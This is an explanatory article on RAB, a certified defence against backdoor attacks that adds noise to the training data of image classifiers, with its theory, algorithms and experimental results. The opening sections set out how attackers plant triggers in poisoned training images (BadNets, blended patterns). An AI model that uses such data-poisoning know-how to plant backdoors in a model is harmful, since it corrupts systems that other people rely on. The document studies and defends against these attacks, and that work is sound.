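# RAB: Certified Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks by Randomized Smoothing of the Training Data

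## Backdoor attacks and what RAB guarantees

RAB (from "robustness against backdoor attacks") is a method for training a machine-learning classifier on data that an attacker may have tampered with. The defender makes many copies of the dataset, adds fresh random noise to each, trains one model per copy and lets the models vote on every new input. If the winning answer leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that it would have been the same without the patterns an attacker hid in the training data, so long as those patterns are small and few. Maurice Weber, Bojan Karlaš and Ce Zhang at ETH Zurich and Xiaojun Xu and Bo Li at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign developed the method. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) first described it in March 2020, and Weber and colleagues presented the final version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2023.

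### How a backdoor attack works

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, including horses and airplanes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker gains access to the training images, slightly changes the same four pixels in a few photographs of horses, and relabels those photographs "airplane". Someone else then trains a neural network on the 50,000 images. The network learns to recognize horses and airplanes from the unaltered images, but it also learns from the altered ones to associate the four-pixel mark with "airplane". It classifies ordinary photographs about as accurately as it would have without the attack, so a routine accuracy check doesn't reveal the problem. When the attacker later adds the mark to a new photograph of a horse, the network classifies it as an airplane.

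The planted pattern is called the trigger, and the altered training images are poisoned examples. (The four-pixel mark and the "airplane" target are among those that Weber and colleagues used in their own experiments.)

Triggers can be very small. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a handwritten-digit classifier that was triggered by one bright pixel in the corner of the image. When they aimed at a single target digit, the error rate on images without the pixel rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to output the target digit on at most 0.09% of images with it. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their backdoored traffic-sign detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

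In that work the attacker was the party who trained the model. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu et al., 2017) showed that a backdoor attack can succeed with much less access. The attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data, and added only about 50 poisoned examples to a face-recognition dataset of some 600,000. The trained model then gave the attacker's chosen answer on more than 90% of inputs containing the trigger. Some of the triggers were faint patterns blended across the whole image, a technique that RAB's experiments reuse.

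According to the survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a user can let in a backdoor by adopting a third party's dataset, training service or trained model. RAB addresses the case of an untrusted dataset, where the attacker controls only some of the data and the defender controls everything that happens afterwards.

### Why researchers wanted a proof

Some earlier defences filter out training examples that look anomalous, some try to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, and others inspect test images. These defences are empirical, meaning that they work on the attacks their designers tried, which is weak evidence that they will stop an attacker who has studied them. Li and colleagues report that later attacks designed around these defences got past almost all of them. Filtering also had a poor record against data poisoning more broadly. In *Stronger Data Poisoning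 Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) built three attacks that evaded a wide range of filters. The attacks were meant to reduce the model's general accuracy, not to plant a trigger, and with just 3% poisoned data they raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24%.

Research on evasion attacks had already gone through a cycle of defences being proposed and then broken. An evasion attack alters only the input to a trained model, typically by changing an image so slightly that a person sees no difference. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, recounts how one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting such inputs and another team circumvented thirteen published defences. Researchers escaped this cycle through certification, which proves that no alteration below a stated size can change the model's answer on a given input.

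Among the most successful certification techniques is randomized smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave it. Start with any classifier f. To classify an image x, make many copies of it, add random Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every copy, run f on all of them, and return the most common answer. That procedure is itself a classifier, the smoothed classifier g:

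g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest

They prove that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every alteration δ whose L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes) is below a radius R. R grows with the noise scale σ and the margin between the leading answer and the runner-up.

This holds because the noise is much larger than the attacker's alteration, so the noisy copies of x and the noisy copies of x + δ are largely the same population of images. The votes f casts on them must therefore be similar, and if "horse" wins by a wide margin around x, it also wins around x + δ.

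Cohen and colleagues certified that a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs, would correctly classify 49% of test images under any perturbation within an L2 norm of 0.5. Its accuracy without an attack was 67%. At a norm of 3.0, the best certified accuracy fell to 12%. The guarantees are real, but they cover only small perturbations and reduce the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

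That theorem is useful to RAB mainly because it holds for any function f, and its noisy argument can be a training set instead of a test image.

### The attacker and the defender

Weber and colleagues define a base classifier h(x, D) that depends on both the test input x and the training set D. Evaluating h means training a model on D and then using it to classify x. The smoothed classifier g(x, D) returns the class that h predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to the features (here, the pixels) of every training example, while the labels are left unchanged. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) fits several such defences into one scheme, in which RAB is the case that adds Gaussian noise to the features and uses the whole dataset rather than a subsample.

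Now the attack. The honest training set has n examples, each a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) of features and label. The attacker chooses r of them, adds a pattern δᵢ to the features of each, and may replace the label yᵢ with a label ỹᵢ of the attacker's choosing. The result is the training set that the defender actually receives:

D(Ω) = {(x₁ + δ₁, ỹ₁), …, (xᵣ + δᵣ, ỹᵣ), (xᵣ₊₁, yᵣ₊₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}

Ω is the trigger that the attacker adds to a test input. In the simplest attack, every δᵢ is Ω, the same four-pixel mark, but the mathematics also allows a different pattern in each poisoned example. The attack succeeds on a test input x when h(x + Ω, D(Ω)) is the attacker's target class.

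The guarantee depends on the combined size of the patterns, not their shape. That size is the square root of ‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖², where ‖δᵢ‖ is the L2 norm of one pattern. If the attacker uses the same pattern δ throughout, the combined size is √r · ‖δ‖. A pattern with norm 0.1, the size in the paper's main experiments, has a combined size of 0.5 across 25 training images and 1.0 across 100. A defender who expects more poisoned examples can therefore certify robustness only against fainter patterns.

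In the published version, Weber and colleagues require the defender to control the training process and to assume upper bounds on the norm of the trigger and on r. Control of training rules out the malicious trainer of the *BadNets* experiments. Only the certificate requires the two bounds, so someone who wants the voting models as a defence without a proof can omit them.

A defender might have decent grounds for a bound on r, for instance if an untrusted supplier contributed a known number of files. A bound on the norm is harder to justify, since an attacker can always use a brighter mark. RAB offers no way to estimate either bound from the data. The certification procedure takes both as inputs and computes a radius for the test input. It returns an answer if the radius is large enough and abstains otherwise.

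### Reading the guarantee

Write D(∅) for the received training set with the patterns taken out, so that every δᵢ is zero. Then the guarantee is this. If the combined size of the patterns is below the certified radius R, then

g(x + Ω, D(Ω)) = g(x + Ω, D(∅))

The left side is the prediction of the smoothed classifier, trained on the data as received, for an input that carries the trigger. The theorem connects this prediction, which the defender can compute, to the right side, which the defender can't compute because it requires a training set they have never seen. The defender calculates R for each test input from the votes on the left side, without needing clean data. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty because the defender trains a finite number of models and can only estimate the vote shares.

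For the marked photograph of a horse, the two sides line up like this:

| | Left side (what the defender has) | Right side (the comparison) |
|---|---|---|
| Test input | horse with the mark | horse with the mark |
| Poisoned training images | horses with the mark | horses without the mark |
| Labels on those images | "airplane" | "airplane" |

Only the middle row differs. A backdoor works because the model has learned to connect the mark with a label. A model trained on D(∅) could not have learned that connection, because the mark was not in its training data. If the real classifier gives the same answer as that model, the attacker gained nothing on this input by planting the mark in the training data.

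As the bottom row shows, the right-hand model is still trained on the attacker's labels. Setting every δᵢ to zero in the equations restores the pixels but leaves every ỹᵢ as the attacker set it, so the model still learns from some unmarked horses labelled "airplane". The paper's wording can suggest instead that this model was trained on the original dataset, before the attack. Weber and colleagues sometimes refer carefully to a dataset with clean features, but they write "the clean dataset" when explaining certified accuracy and "the clean training set" when discussing their results.

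If only a handful of horses among thousands are mislabelled, the difference may be slight. But if half are mislabelled, the comparison model will classify horses poorly, and agreeing with it is much less useful. The generous reading is correct for one kind of attack, which Li and colleagues call a clean-label attack. The attacker poisons only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone, so restoring the features restores the honest dataset.

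The trigger is on the test input on both sides of the equation, so certifying the prediction for the horse photograph with the trigger guarantees nothing about the prediction for the same photograph without it. The defender could also submit the photograph without the trigger and perhaps certify that prediction against the same changes to the training data, but no step in the argument implies that the two predictions agree.

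RAB's guarantee differs here from the one for evasion attacks, in which g(x + δ) = g(x) links the altered input directly to the original. Suppose the mark also works as an evasion attack, so that even a model with no backdoor would take the marked horse for an airplane. RAB can then certify the answer "airplane", and the certificate is valid because the planted patterns didn't change the answer. The general theorem in *RAB* allows for changes to the test input and the training set together, but the certificate that the method issues covers only changes to the training set. Certifying both at once was still a challenge six years later, according to *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026).

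RAB guarantees that the answer is the same, but that answer can still be wrong. To measure correctness as well, Weber and colleagues use certified accuracy, the share of evaluated inputs for which the certified radius exceeds the size of the trigger and the predicted class is the true one. In their main results they evaluate only triggered inputs that fooled an undefended model. A success might be a horse image with the trigger that the undefended model classified as an airplane and RAB provably classifies as a horse. Computing certified accuracy requires a test set with known labels. A defender who uses the system on new photographs doesn't have those labels, and gets only the guarantee that the answer is the same.

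## From noisy training sets to a certified radius

The certified radius comes from how the models' votes divide between the classes. For a test input x and a training set D, define

q(y | x, D) = P(h(x, D + ε) = y)

where D + ε is the training set with Gaussian noise ε added to its features. This vote share is the fraction of all possible noise draws that lead to the answer y, and g(x, D) returns the class with the largest share.

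Computing the exact shares would require training infinitely many models, but the proof assumes that the defender knows them. On the received training set D(Ω), "horse" has a share of at least p_A for the marked photograph, and every other class, including the runner-up "airplane", has a share of at most p_B. The proof then bounds how much these shares could differ on D(∅), the same training set without the patterns.

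### Telling two noisy datasets apart

Weber and colleagues answer this by treating it as a hypothesis testing problem. A statistician who knows both D(Ω) and D(∅) exactly is given a noisy copy of one of them and has to guess which one it came from. A type I error is to guess D(∅) when the data came from D(Ω), and a type II error is the reverse. If the noise is large compared with the patterns, she will make many mistakes whatever method she uses.

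She can train a model on the noisy dataset, run it on the marked photograph, and guess D(Ω) if the answer is "horse" and D(∅) otherwise. Her type I error rate is then the share of non-horse votes on D(Ω), which is at most 1 − p_A. Her type II error rate is the share of horse votes on D(∅), which is the unknown quantity. If removing the patterns made the share of horse votes fall close to zero, her test would make few errors of either kind. But the noise limits how accurate any test can be, so the share can't fall that far.

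The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, makes that limit precise. It identifies the test with the fewest type II errors for a given rate of type I errors. The best test computes the likelihood ratio (how probable the observed data are under one hypothesis, divided by how probable they are under the other) and compares it with a threshold. Write β\*(t) for the type II error rate of the best test whose type I error rate is at most t. The statistician's model-training test can't beat it, so

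q(horse | x + Ω, D(∅)) ≥ β\*(1 − p_A)

The same trick bounds the runner-up. This time she guesses D(∅) only if the model answers "airplane". Her type I error rate is at most p_B, and her type II error rate is one minus the airplane share on D(∅), so that share is at most 1 − β\*(p_B). "Horse" is certain to stay ahead if its lowest possible share exceeds the highest possible share of any rival:

β\*(1 − p_A) + β\*(p_B) > 1

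This is Theorem 1 of the paper, applied to changes in the training set. The argument does not depend on the internal structure of h, so it covers decision trees as well as neural networks. AIhub's *Generalizing Randomized Smoothing for Pointwise Certified Defenses to Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) also describes this generality. In *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, Weber (2023) went on to use the Neyman-Pearson approach for image changes such as rotation, and for classifiers that run on quantum computers.

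### The Gaussian radius

To get a number from the theorem, we have to calculate β\* for a particular kind of noise, which is fairly easy for Gaussian noise. If we write the pixels of all n training images in one long row, the whole dataset becomes a single point in a space with very many dimensions. Adding noise turns the point into a round cloud, and removing the patterns shifts the cloud's centre by a distance ‖Δ‖, the combined size of the patterns. The two clouds differ only along the line between their centres, so the other directions don't help the statistician tell the hypotheses apart. Her best test is to measure how far along that line the noisy dataset lies and compare the result with a cut-off. This reduces the problem to two bell curves of width σ whose centres are ‖Δ‖ apart.

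Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Then Theorem 1 becomes a pair of bounds on the vote shares for D(∅):

horse share ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖Δ‖/σ)

airplane share ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖Δ‖/σ)

Suppose "horse" has 90% of the votes on the received data, "airplane" has the other 10%, and σ is 0.5. An attacker who adds a pattern of norm 0.1 to 25 images moves the dataset by a combined distance of 0.5, or one standard deviation. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, "horse" keeps at least Φ(1.28 − 1), or about 61%, of the votes and "airplane" gets at most 39%, so the prediction is safe. The bounds meet at 50% when the combined distance reaches about 0.64, and beyond that the proof no longer applies.

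Setting the lower bound above the upper bound and solving for ‖Δ‖ gives the general condition:

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The right side is the certified radius for the combined patterns. For one shared pattern δ in r images, the condition becomes

‖δ‖ < (σ / (2√r)) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Four times as many poisoned images therefore halve the size of trigger that the defender can certify against.

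The number of pixels in an image and the number of images in the dataset do not appear in the formula. They affect the radius only through the votes, by making it easier or harder for models trained on noisy data to agree. For fixed vote shares, the radius is proportional to the noise scale σ, but heavier noise also hides more of the image, so the models may agree less, which would reduce the radius.

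Other noise gives other conditions. If the noise on each feature is uniform between a and b, each cloud is a box with sharp edges, and what matters is how much the two boxes overlap. Weber and colleagues show that the prediction is safe if

1 − (p_A − p_B)/2 < ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ (1 − |δᵢⱼ|/(b − a))₊

where δᵢⱼ is the change to feature j of training example i, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The product on the right is the overlapping fraction. If the attacker changes even one feature by more than b − a, the boxes don't overlap at all, a single look at the data gives the answer away, and no certificate is possible. The shape of the trigger also matters here, as it doesn't with Gaussian noise. Take noise of width 1 and unanimous votes, so that the overlap has to exceed one half. A change of 0.1 to one feature is then certifiable across six images (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Spread the same L2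 norm over four features, at 0.05 each, and the limit is three images (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). Weber and colleagues found that Gaussian noise gives the better radius and used it in their experiments.

### Why the radius can't be improved from the votes alone

Theorem 2 states that the condition in Theorem 1 is tight. Whenever a set of patterns violates the condition, some base classifier produces exactly the vote shares p_A and p_B on the received data but has a smoothed prediction that differs after the change. (The theorem assumes that the two shares are possible given the number of classes.) A defender who knows only the vote shares can't rule that classifier out, so no proof could certify a larger radius from the same information.

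The classifier in the proof is the best statistical test. It checks where the training set lies along the line between D(Ω) and D(∅), and answers "horse" on one side and "airplane" on the other, ignoring what the photographs show. Ordinary training is unlikely to behave like this, so a real ensemble may well withstand triggers larger than its certified radius. Proving that it does would require some further fact about the training procedure, and the general theorem was deliberately stated without one.

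### Training the ensemble

The practical method replaces the infinite population of models with a sample of N. Algorithm 1 in the paper trains them. For each k from 1 to N, the defender does the following:

1. Draw independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ for every feature of every training example.
2. Add the noise to the received dataset, patterns and all, and leave the labels alone.
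3. Train a model h_k on the result.
4. Compute a hash of the trained model file, use it as the seed of a random number generator, and draw one noise vector u_k the size of a test input.
5. Store h_k and u_k together.

Weber and colleagues used N = 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and N = 200 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They set σ to 0.5 on MNIST and 0.2 on the other two. The defender doesn't need to know which examples the attacker altered, or even whether there was an attack. But the noise must be independent of the patterns, so the defender should draw it after the data arrive, in a way an attacker can't predict.

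The fourth step adds noise to the test image, at the same strength as the training noise, so that it resembles the images the models were trained on. RAB reports that accuracy suffered badly on clean test images because every model in the ensemble had learned from noisy ones.

But the theorem is about noise in the training set, so it isn't obvious that it still applies when noise is also added to the test image. RAB solves this by generating the test noise u_k from a hash of the trained model h_k. The hash function, SHA-256, turns any file into a 256-bit number and always gives the same number for the same file, so u_k is a fixed function of h_k. A single procedure can therefore train a model, hash it, generate u_k from the hash, add u_k to the test image and classify the sum. This procedure takes a test image and a training set and returns a class, so it is itself a base classifier, and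 Theorem 1 holds for any base classifier.

Removing a faint pattern from the training data changes the model file slightly, which changes the hash, and therefore the test noise, completely. This doesn't affect the proof, which compares how often each answer comes up across all the noisy versions of D(Ω) with how often it comes up across all the noisy versions of D(∅). It doesn't compare individual models with their counterparts on the other dataset. For the same reason, Weber and colleagues point out that any hash function would work, because the noise only needs to be deterministic.

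RAB may not even need the hash for its certificate. It states that drawing independent noise vectors for the test image would give a weaker bound, but doesn't show why. Its Gaussian result allows independent noise on the test input, and the resulting radius depends only on the noise in the training set, so one independent vector per model should give the same certificate. The Neyman-Pearson lemma also covers randomized tests, so the random shuffling in ordinary neural-network training isn't a problem either, as long as it doesn't depend on the attacker's patterns. On this reading, the certificate comes from the noise, and the hash is a convenient way to make predictions reproducible.

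### Certifying one prediction

Algorithm 2 takes a test input, the stored models, the noise scale, and the defender's assumed bounds on the trigger norm ‖δ‖ and the number of poisoned examples r. It then works as follows:

1. Add u_k to the test input and classify it with h_k, for all N models.
2. Count the votes and find the two leading classes.
3. Turn the two counts into bounds p_A and p_B on the true vote shares, with an error rate of α = 0.001.
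4. If p_A is larger than p_B, compute the radius for a single shared trigger from the formula with √r.
5. If that radius is at least ‖δ‖, return the leading class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The third step is necessary because the N models are only a sample. If 900 of 1,000 models vote "horse", the true share might be 90%, but it might also be 88%. The number of horse votes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a biased coin. For 900 votes out of 1,000, a standard confidence bound puts the true share above about 0.867 with 99.9% confidence.

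Weber and colleagues write that they compute lower confidence bounds for both p_A and p_B, which looks like a slip, because the theorem needs an upper bound for the runner-up. If the vote is unanimous, the lower bound on the runner-up's share is zero, and Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity, so the formula would return an infinite radius. Their plots show certified accuracy falling suddenly to zero at a finite radius, which suggests that they didn't follow the text literally in their experiments. A safe choice is p_B = 1 − p_A, because the two shares can't sum to more than 1. The combined radius then simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

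An attacker could also try to make the system abstain so often that it isn't much use. Weber and colleagues report abstention rates between 1.9% and 6.0% for their neural networks, depending on the dataset and the trigger. They add that a variation of the theorem could certify a radius within which the system would not abstain.

### How the number of models limits the radius

Suppose that all 1,000 models agree. The true share could still be slightly below 100%, because a share of p produces 1,000 votes out of 1,000 with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰. The lower bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 0.001:

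p_A = 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.9931

With σ = 0.5 and p_B = 1 − p_A, the combined radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9931) ≈ 0.5 × 2.46 ≈ 1.23. If the attacker poisons six images with the same trigger, the radius for that trigger is 1.23/√6 ≈ 0.50. The table repeats the calculation for the other settings that Weber and colleagues used, and for a vote that isn't unanimous.

| Models (N) | Noise scale (σ) | Votes for the winner | p_A | Combined radius | Radius per trigger, r = 6 |
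|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 900 | 0.867 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 200 | 0.966 | 0.365 | 0.15 |

The unanimous rows give the largest certified radius any test input can have at that noise scale, ensemble size and error rate. For a trigger of norm 0.1, the radius in the third row allows for 24 poisoned images and the one in the last row for 13.

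Training more models raises the ceiling on the combined radius only slowly. With σ = 0.5, going from 1,000 models to 10,000 raises it from 1.23 to about 1.60. Doubling the 1.23 to 2.46 would take roughly 16 million models. Nearest-neighbour classifiers avoid this ceiling because Weber and colleagues can compute these classifiers' vote shares exactly instead of sampling.

### What the error rate covers

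The error rate of 0.001 applies to one test input at a time. If a defender certifies 10,000 predictions, at most ten will rest on an overestimate of the winner's share, on average over many possible ensembles. But the defender has only one ensemble, and the same models vote on every input, so the errors could be concentrated in the few ensembles trained with an unlucky draw of noise. Weber and colleagues don't discuss this joint error.

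For a fixed list of inputs, the defender can be 99.9% confident in all 10,000 certificates at once by dividing the error rate by 10,000 and using α = 0.0000001 for each. With 1,000 unanimous models and σ = 0.5, this lowers the maximum combined radius only from 1.23 to about 1.07. The correction works if the choice of inputs doesn't depend on the ensemble. Someone who can query the finished system many times could look for photographs on which these 1,000 models happen to agree more than the full population would, and neither error rate applies to inputs found that way.

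## Image results and the cost of training many models

Weber and colleagues tested RAB by taking networks already trained on clean data and fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a small set of new images. The attacker could poison only this fine-tuning set, which was 0.1% of the training images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1% for ImageNette. The researchers updated every weight because in early trials it was hard to plant a backdoor by updating only some of them.

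Each network trained on very few images. For MNIST, it trained on 60 of the 60,000 images (0.1%), and the attacker poisoned six of those (10%). For CIFAR-10, it trained on 50 images, and the attacker poisoned two or three (5%). For ImageNette, it trained on about 100 of roughly 10,000 images, and about five of those had the trigger.

The attacker's trigger was a single pixel in the middle of the image, a group of four pixels, or a faint random pattern blended across the whole image. Each trigger had an L2 norm of 0.1, on a scale where a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1. The one-pixel trigger changes its pixel by a tenth of the range. The blended trigger spreads the same norm over every pixel. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the typical change is about a fifteenth of one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file, so saving the image in such a file would erase the trigger.

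The radius formula shows how large a majority a certificate needs in each setting. The last column below assumes p_B = 1 − p_A and uses the 99.9% confidence bound.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning images | Poisoned images | σ | Models (N) | Combined trigger size | Votes needed to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60 | 6 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.24 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 2 or 3 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.14 to 0.17 | 80 to 85% |
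| ImageNette | about 100 | about 5 | 0.2 | 200 | 0.22 | 94% |

ImageNette is the hardest case because it combines light noise with a small ensemble.

These figures follow Algorithm 2, which divides the radius by √r. But Weber and colleagues define certified accuracy by comparing the trigger norm with the combined radius, without mentioning r. If they didn't divide by √r when computing their results, the certified accuracies below are somewhat too high.

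### Accuracy on the images that fooled the undefended model

The robust and certified accuracies in the next table are measured only on triggered test images that fooled an undefended model trained on the same poisoned data, so that model scores 0% on them. Benign accuracy is measured on ordinary test images.

| Dataset | Trigger | Benign, undefended | Benign, RAB | Empirical robust, RAB | Certified, RAB |
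|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | one-pixel | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| MNIST | four-pixel | 92.7% | 92.6% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| MNIST | blended | 92.9% | 92.6% | 39.6% | 23.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | one-pixel | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | four-pixel | 59.4% | 56.8% | 42.8% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | blended | 60.5% | 56.8% | 42.8% | 24.1% |
| ImageNette | one-pixel | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |
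| ImageNette | four-pixel | 93.7% | 91.5% | 38.4% | 12.6% |
| ImageNette | blended | 94.8% | 91.8% | 29.9% | 9.2% |

RAB lowers ordinary accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on MNIST and 3.7 on CIFAR-10. It classifies about four in ten of the fooling images correctly, and it certifies roughly a quarter of them on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 9% to 16% on ImageNette. When Weber and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, the standard deviation was below one percentage point in most cases. The largest was 1.4 points, for certified accuracy on ImageNette with the blended trigger.

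An ensemble with 92.6% benign accuracy on MNIST gets only 41% of these images right, probably in large part because of how the images were selected. Weber and colleagues don't give the attack's success rate in these experiments, but their ImageNette results put a rough limit on it. Certified accuracy at small radii was around 80% over all test cases with the blended trigger. RAB got only 29.9% of the fooling images right, so they can't have made up more than about three in ten of the test cases.

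The images that fooled the model were therefore a minority, and probably a difficult one, so the headline figures are a harsh measure of how RAB does on triggered images in general. They are also a noisy measure of how well it removes backdoors, because an attack counts as a success whenever the model outputs the target class, which may include images that the model would have misclassified without any trigger.

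RAB's low abstention rates seem inconsistent with the table. On MNIST with the one-pixel trigger, RAB classified 41.2% of the fooling images correctly but certified only 23.5%. Algorithm 2 would abstain on the difference, so its abstention rate on these images should be at least 17.7%, yet the reported rate is 3.3%. The reported rate must either cover a broader set of test images or count only votes with no clear winner. Users who want certified answers on difficult inputs can expect many more abstentions than it suggests.

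### Comparison with empirical defences

Weber and colleagues ran six other defences on the same attacks, none of which offers a certificate. Activation Clustering groups training examples by their activity in the network's last hidden layer and removes the suspicious groups. Spectral Signatures uses a matrix decomposition of similar features to look for outliers, and the Sphere defence discards the 15% of examples that look most anomalous. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and uses it to find poisoned examples. SCAn uses a small clean dataset to model what each class should look like, then removes the group that fits worst. Mixup keeps all the data and trains the network on weighted blends of four images at a time.

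On MNIST, Neural Cleanse had an empirical robust accuracy of 76.2% with the one-pixel trigger, 79.9% with the four-pixel trigger and 63.0% with the blended trigger. Activation Clustering got between 57% and 64%, RAB got about 40%, and Spectral Signatures and Sphere never exceeded 3.4%. On CIFAR-10, RAB did best with 43%, while no other method exceeded 32%.

On ImageNette, Neural Cleanse again scored highest, at 67% to 70%. Weber and colleagues write that RAB outperformed about half of the other methods on both MNIST and ImageNette, but their table doesn't support this for ImageNette, where RAB beat two of the six other methods with the one-pixel trigger, none with the four-pixel trigger, and one with the blended pattern.

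The paper attributes RAB's lead on CIFAR-10 to the network's low accuracy. A network that is right only 60% of the time has less informative internal features, which hurts defences that analyse those features, whereas RAB only adds noise. The size of the dataset may also matter. Finding two or three anomalies among 50 images is statistically difficult, and most of these defences would normally have thousands of examples. The comparison is fair for this setting, but it is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on a full dataset.

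The ranking also changed with the attacker's goal. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts each class to the next one, so a marked 3 is classified as a 4. The model's output depends on both the digit and the trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to find for a defence that looks for a single pattern leading to a single class. On MNIST, Neural Cleanse fell to between 28% and 30%, while RAB rose to between 51% and 60%, the best result of any method. RAB's certified accuracy against this attack was 24% to 40%.

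Under this attack, RAB's empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 43% to 25%, and its certified accuracy fell from about 24% to 11%, though Weber and colleagues describe the results as decreasing "a little." Mixup did better than RAB on ImageNette for all three triggers.

The experiments also included a much stronger attack, with a 4-by-4-pixel trigger in 20% of the fine-tuning images. The trigger's norm was 4 on MNIST and about 6.9 on the two colour datasets. Certified accuracy was 0% on all three datasets, and even a unanimous vote could not have raised it. On MNIST, the 12 poisoned images have a combined trigger size of about 13.9, but 1,000 unanimous models can certify a combined radius of at most 1.23 at that noise scale, which is too small for even one such image.

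Even without a certificate, RAB correctly classified 42% of the fooling images on MNIST, 27% on CIFAR-10 and 46% on ImageNette. Neural Cleanse, an existing defence, scored 71%, 26% and 75%. Noisy training therefore has some practical effect well beyond the range of the proof, but Neural Cleanse worked much better on MNIST and ImageNette.

### Which parts of the method matter

Adding noise to the test image substantially improved both certified and empirical robust accuracy. Without it, certified accuracy for the one-pixel trigger fell from 23.5% to 12.7% on MNIST, from 24.5% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.9% to 5.1% on ImageNette. Empirical robust accuracy on MNIST fell from 41.2% to 27.0%. The effect was largest when measured over all ImageNette test cases, where certified accuracy at small radii was around 20% without test noise and around 80% with it.

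This experiment compared test noise seeded by a hash of the model with no test noise, so it doesn't show whether the hash itself helps.

Weber and colleagues tested several values of the noise scale σ and found that heavier noise lowered certified accuracy at small radii but raised it at large ones. A defender who expects faint triggers should therefore add less noise than one who expects strong triggers, and has to choose the noise level before training the ensemble.

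The researchers also used differentially private training to make the individual models less sensitive to their data. This method limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to each update. It did not significantly improve certified accuracy, even though models that respond less to individual examples should agree more often. An MNIST example in the public code, AI-secure's *Code Repo of RAB*, limits the norm of the gradients to 5 and adds noise at a scale of 4.

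The raw results from these runs are much higher than the headline results, but they come almost entirely from images on which the attack failed. More than 99% of MNIST inputs were certified and correct at a radius of 0.5, and the attack succeeded on fewer than 1% of those inputs.

RAB also did not appear to protect against evasion attacks. When Weber and colleagues altered ImageNette images to try to fool the whole ensemble, the attack behaved much as it does on an ordinary network.

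### What the ensemble costs

Users can train the ensemble's models in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. Weber and colleagues list this overhead as a major limitation.

The small fine-tuning sets kept the computation low. One pass over 60 images for each of 1,000 models processes 60,000 images, as many as one pass over the full MNIST training set for a single model. If the untrusted data were the full training set, the defender would need 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary training run. The experiments show that RAB is practical for fine-tuning a trusted model on a little untrusted data, but they don't include a run in which the network learns everything from the untrusted dataset.

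After training, RAB must run all N models on each input, so classifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 1,000 passes through a network instead of one. The evasion defence of Cohen and colleagues also classifies many noisy copies of each input, but it needs only one trained model, whereas a RAB user must store all N. For ImageNette, the base model is ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, so the 200 models take up around 9 gigabytes at standard precision.

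A smaller ensemble would be cheaper, but it would also lower the largest radius that the defender can certify.

### Exact votes for nearest-neighbour classifiers

The defender can skip the ensemble when using a K-nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the most common label among the K training examples closest to the test input. This classifier has no weights to train, and the noise only changes which examples are closest. Weber and colleagues found a way to calculate the resulting vote shares exactly.

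Take an email classifier with K = 3 and the classes "spam" and "not spam". The calculation has four steps:

1. For each training email, work out the probability distribution of its distance from the test email once the noise is added. With Gaussian noise, the squared distance divided by σ² follows a standard distribution called the non-central chi-squared. It depends on only two numbers, the count of features and the original squared distance divided by σ².
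2. Divide the range of possible distances into L levels. The chance that a given email lands in a given level is the difference between two values of the cumulative distribution.
3. List the possible tallies among the three nearest emails. "Spam" wins with three votes to none or two to one.
4. For each tally, consider every email that could be the third nearest and every level it could be in. Calculate the probability that the emails closer than this one produce the right tally, and add up the results.

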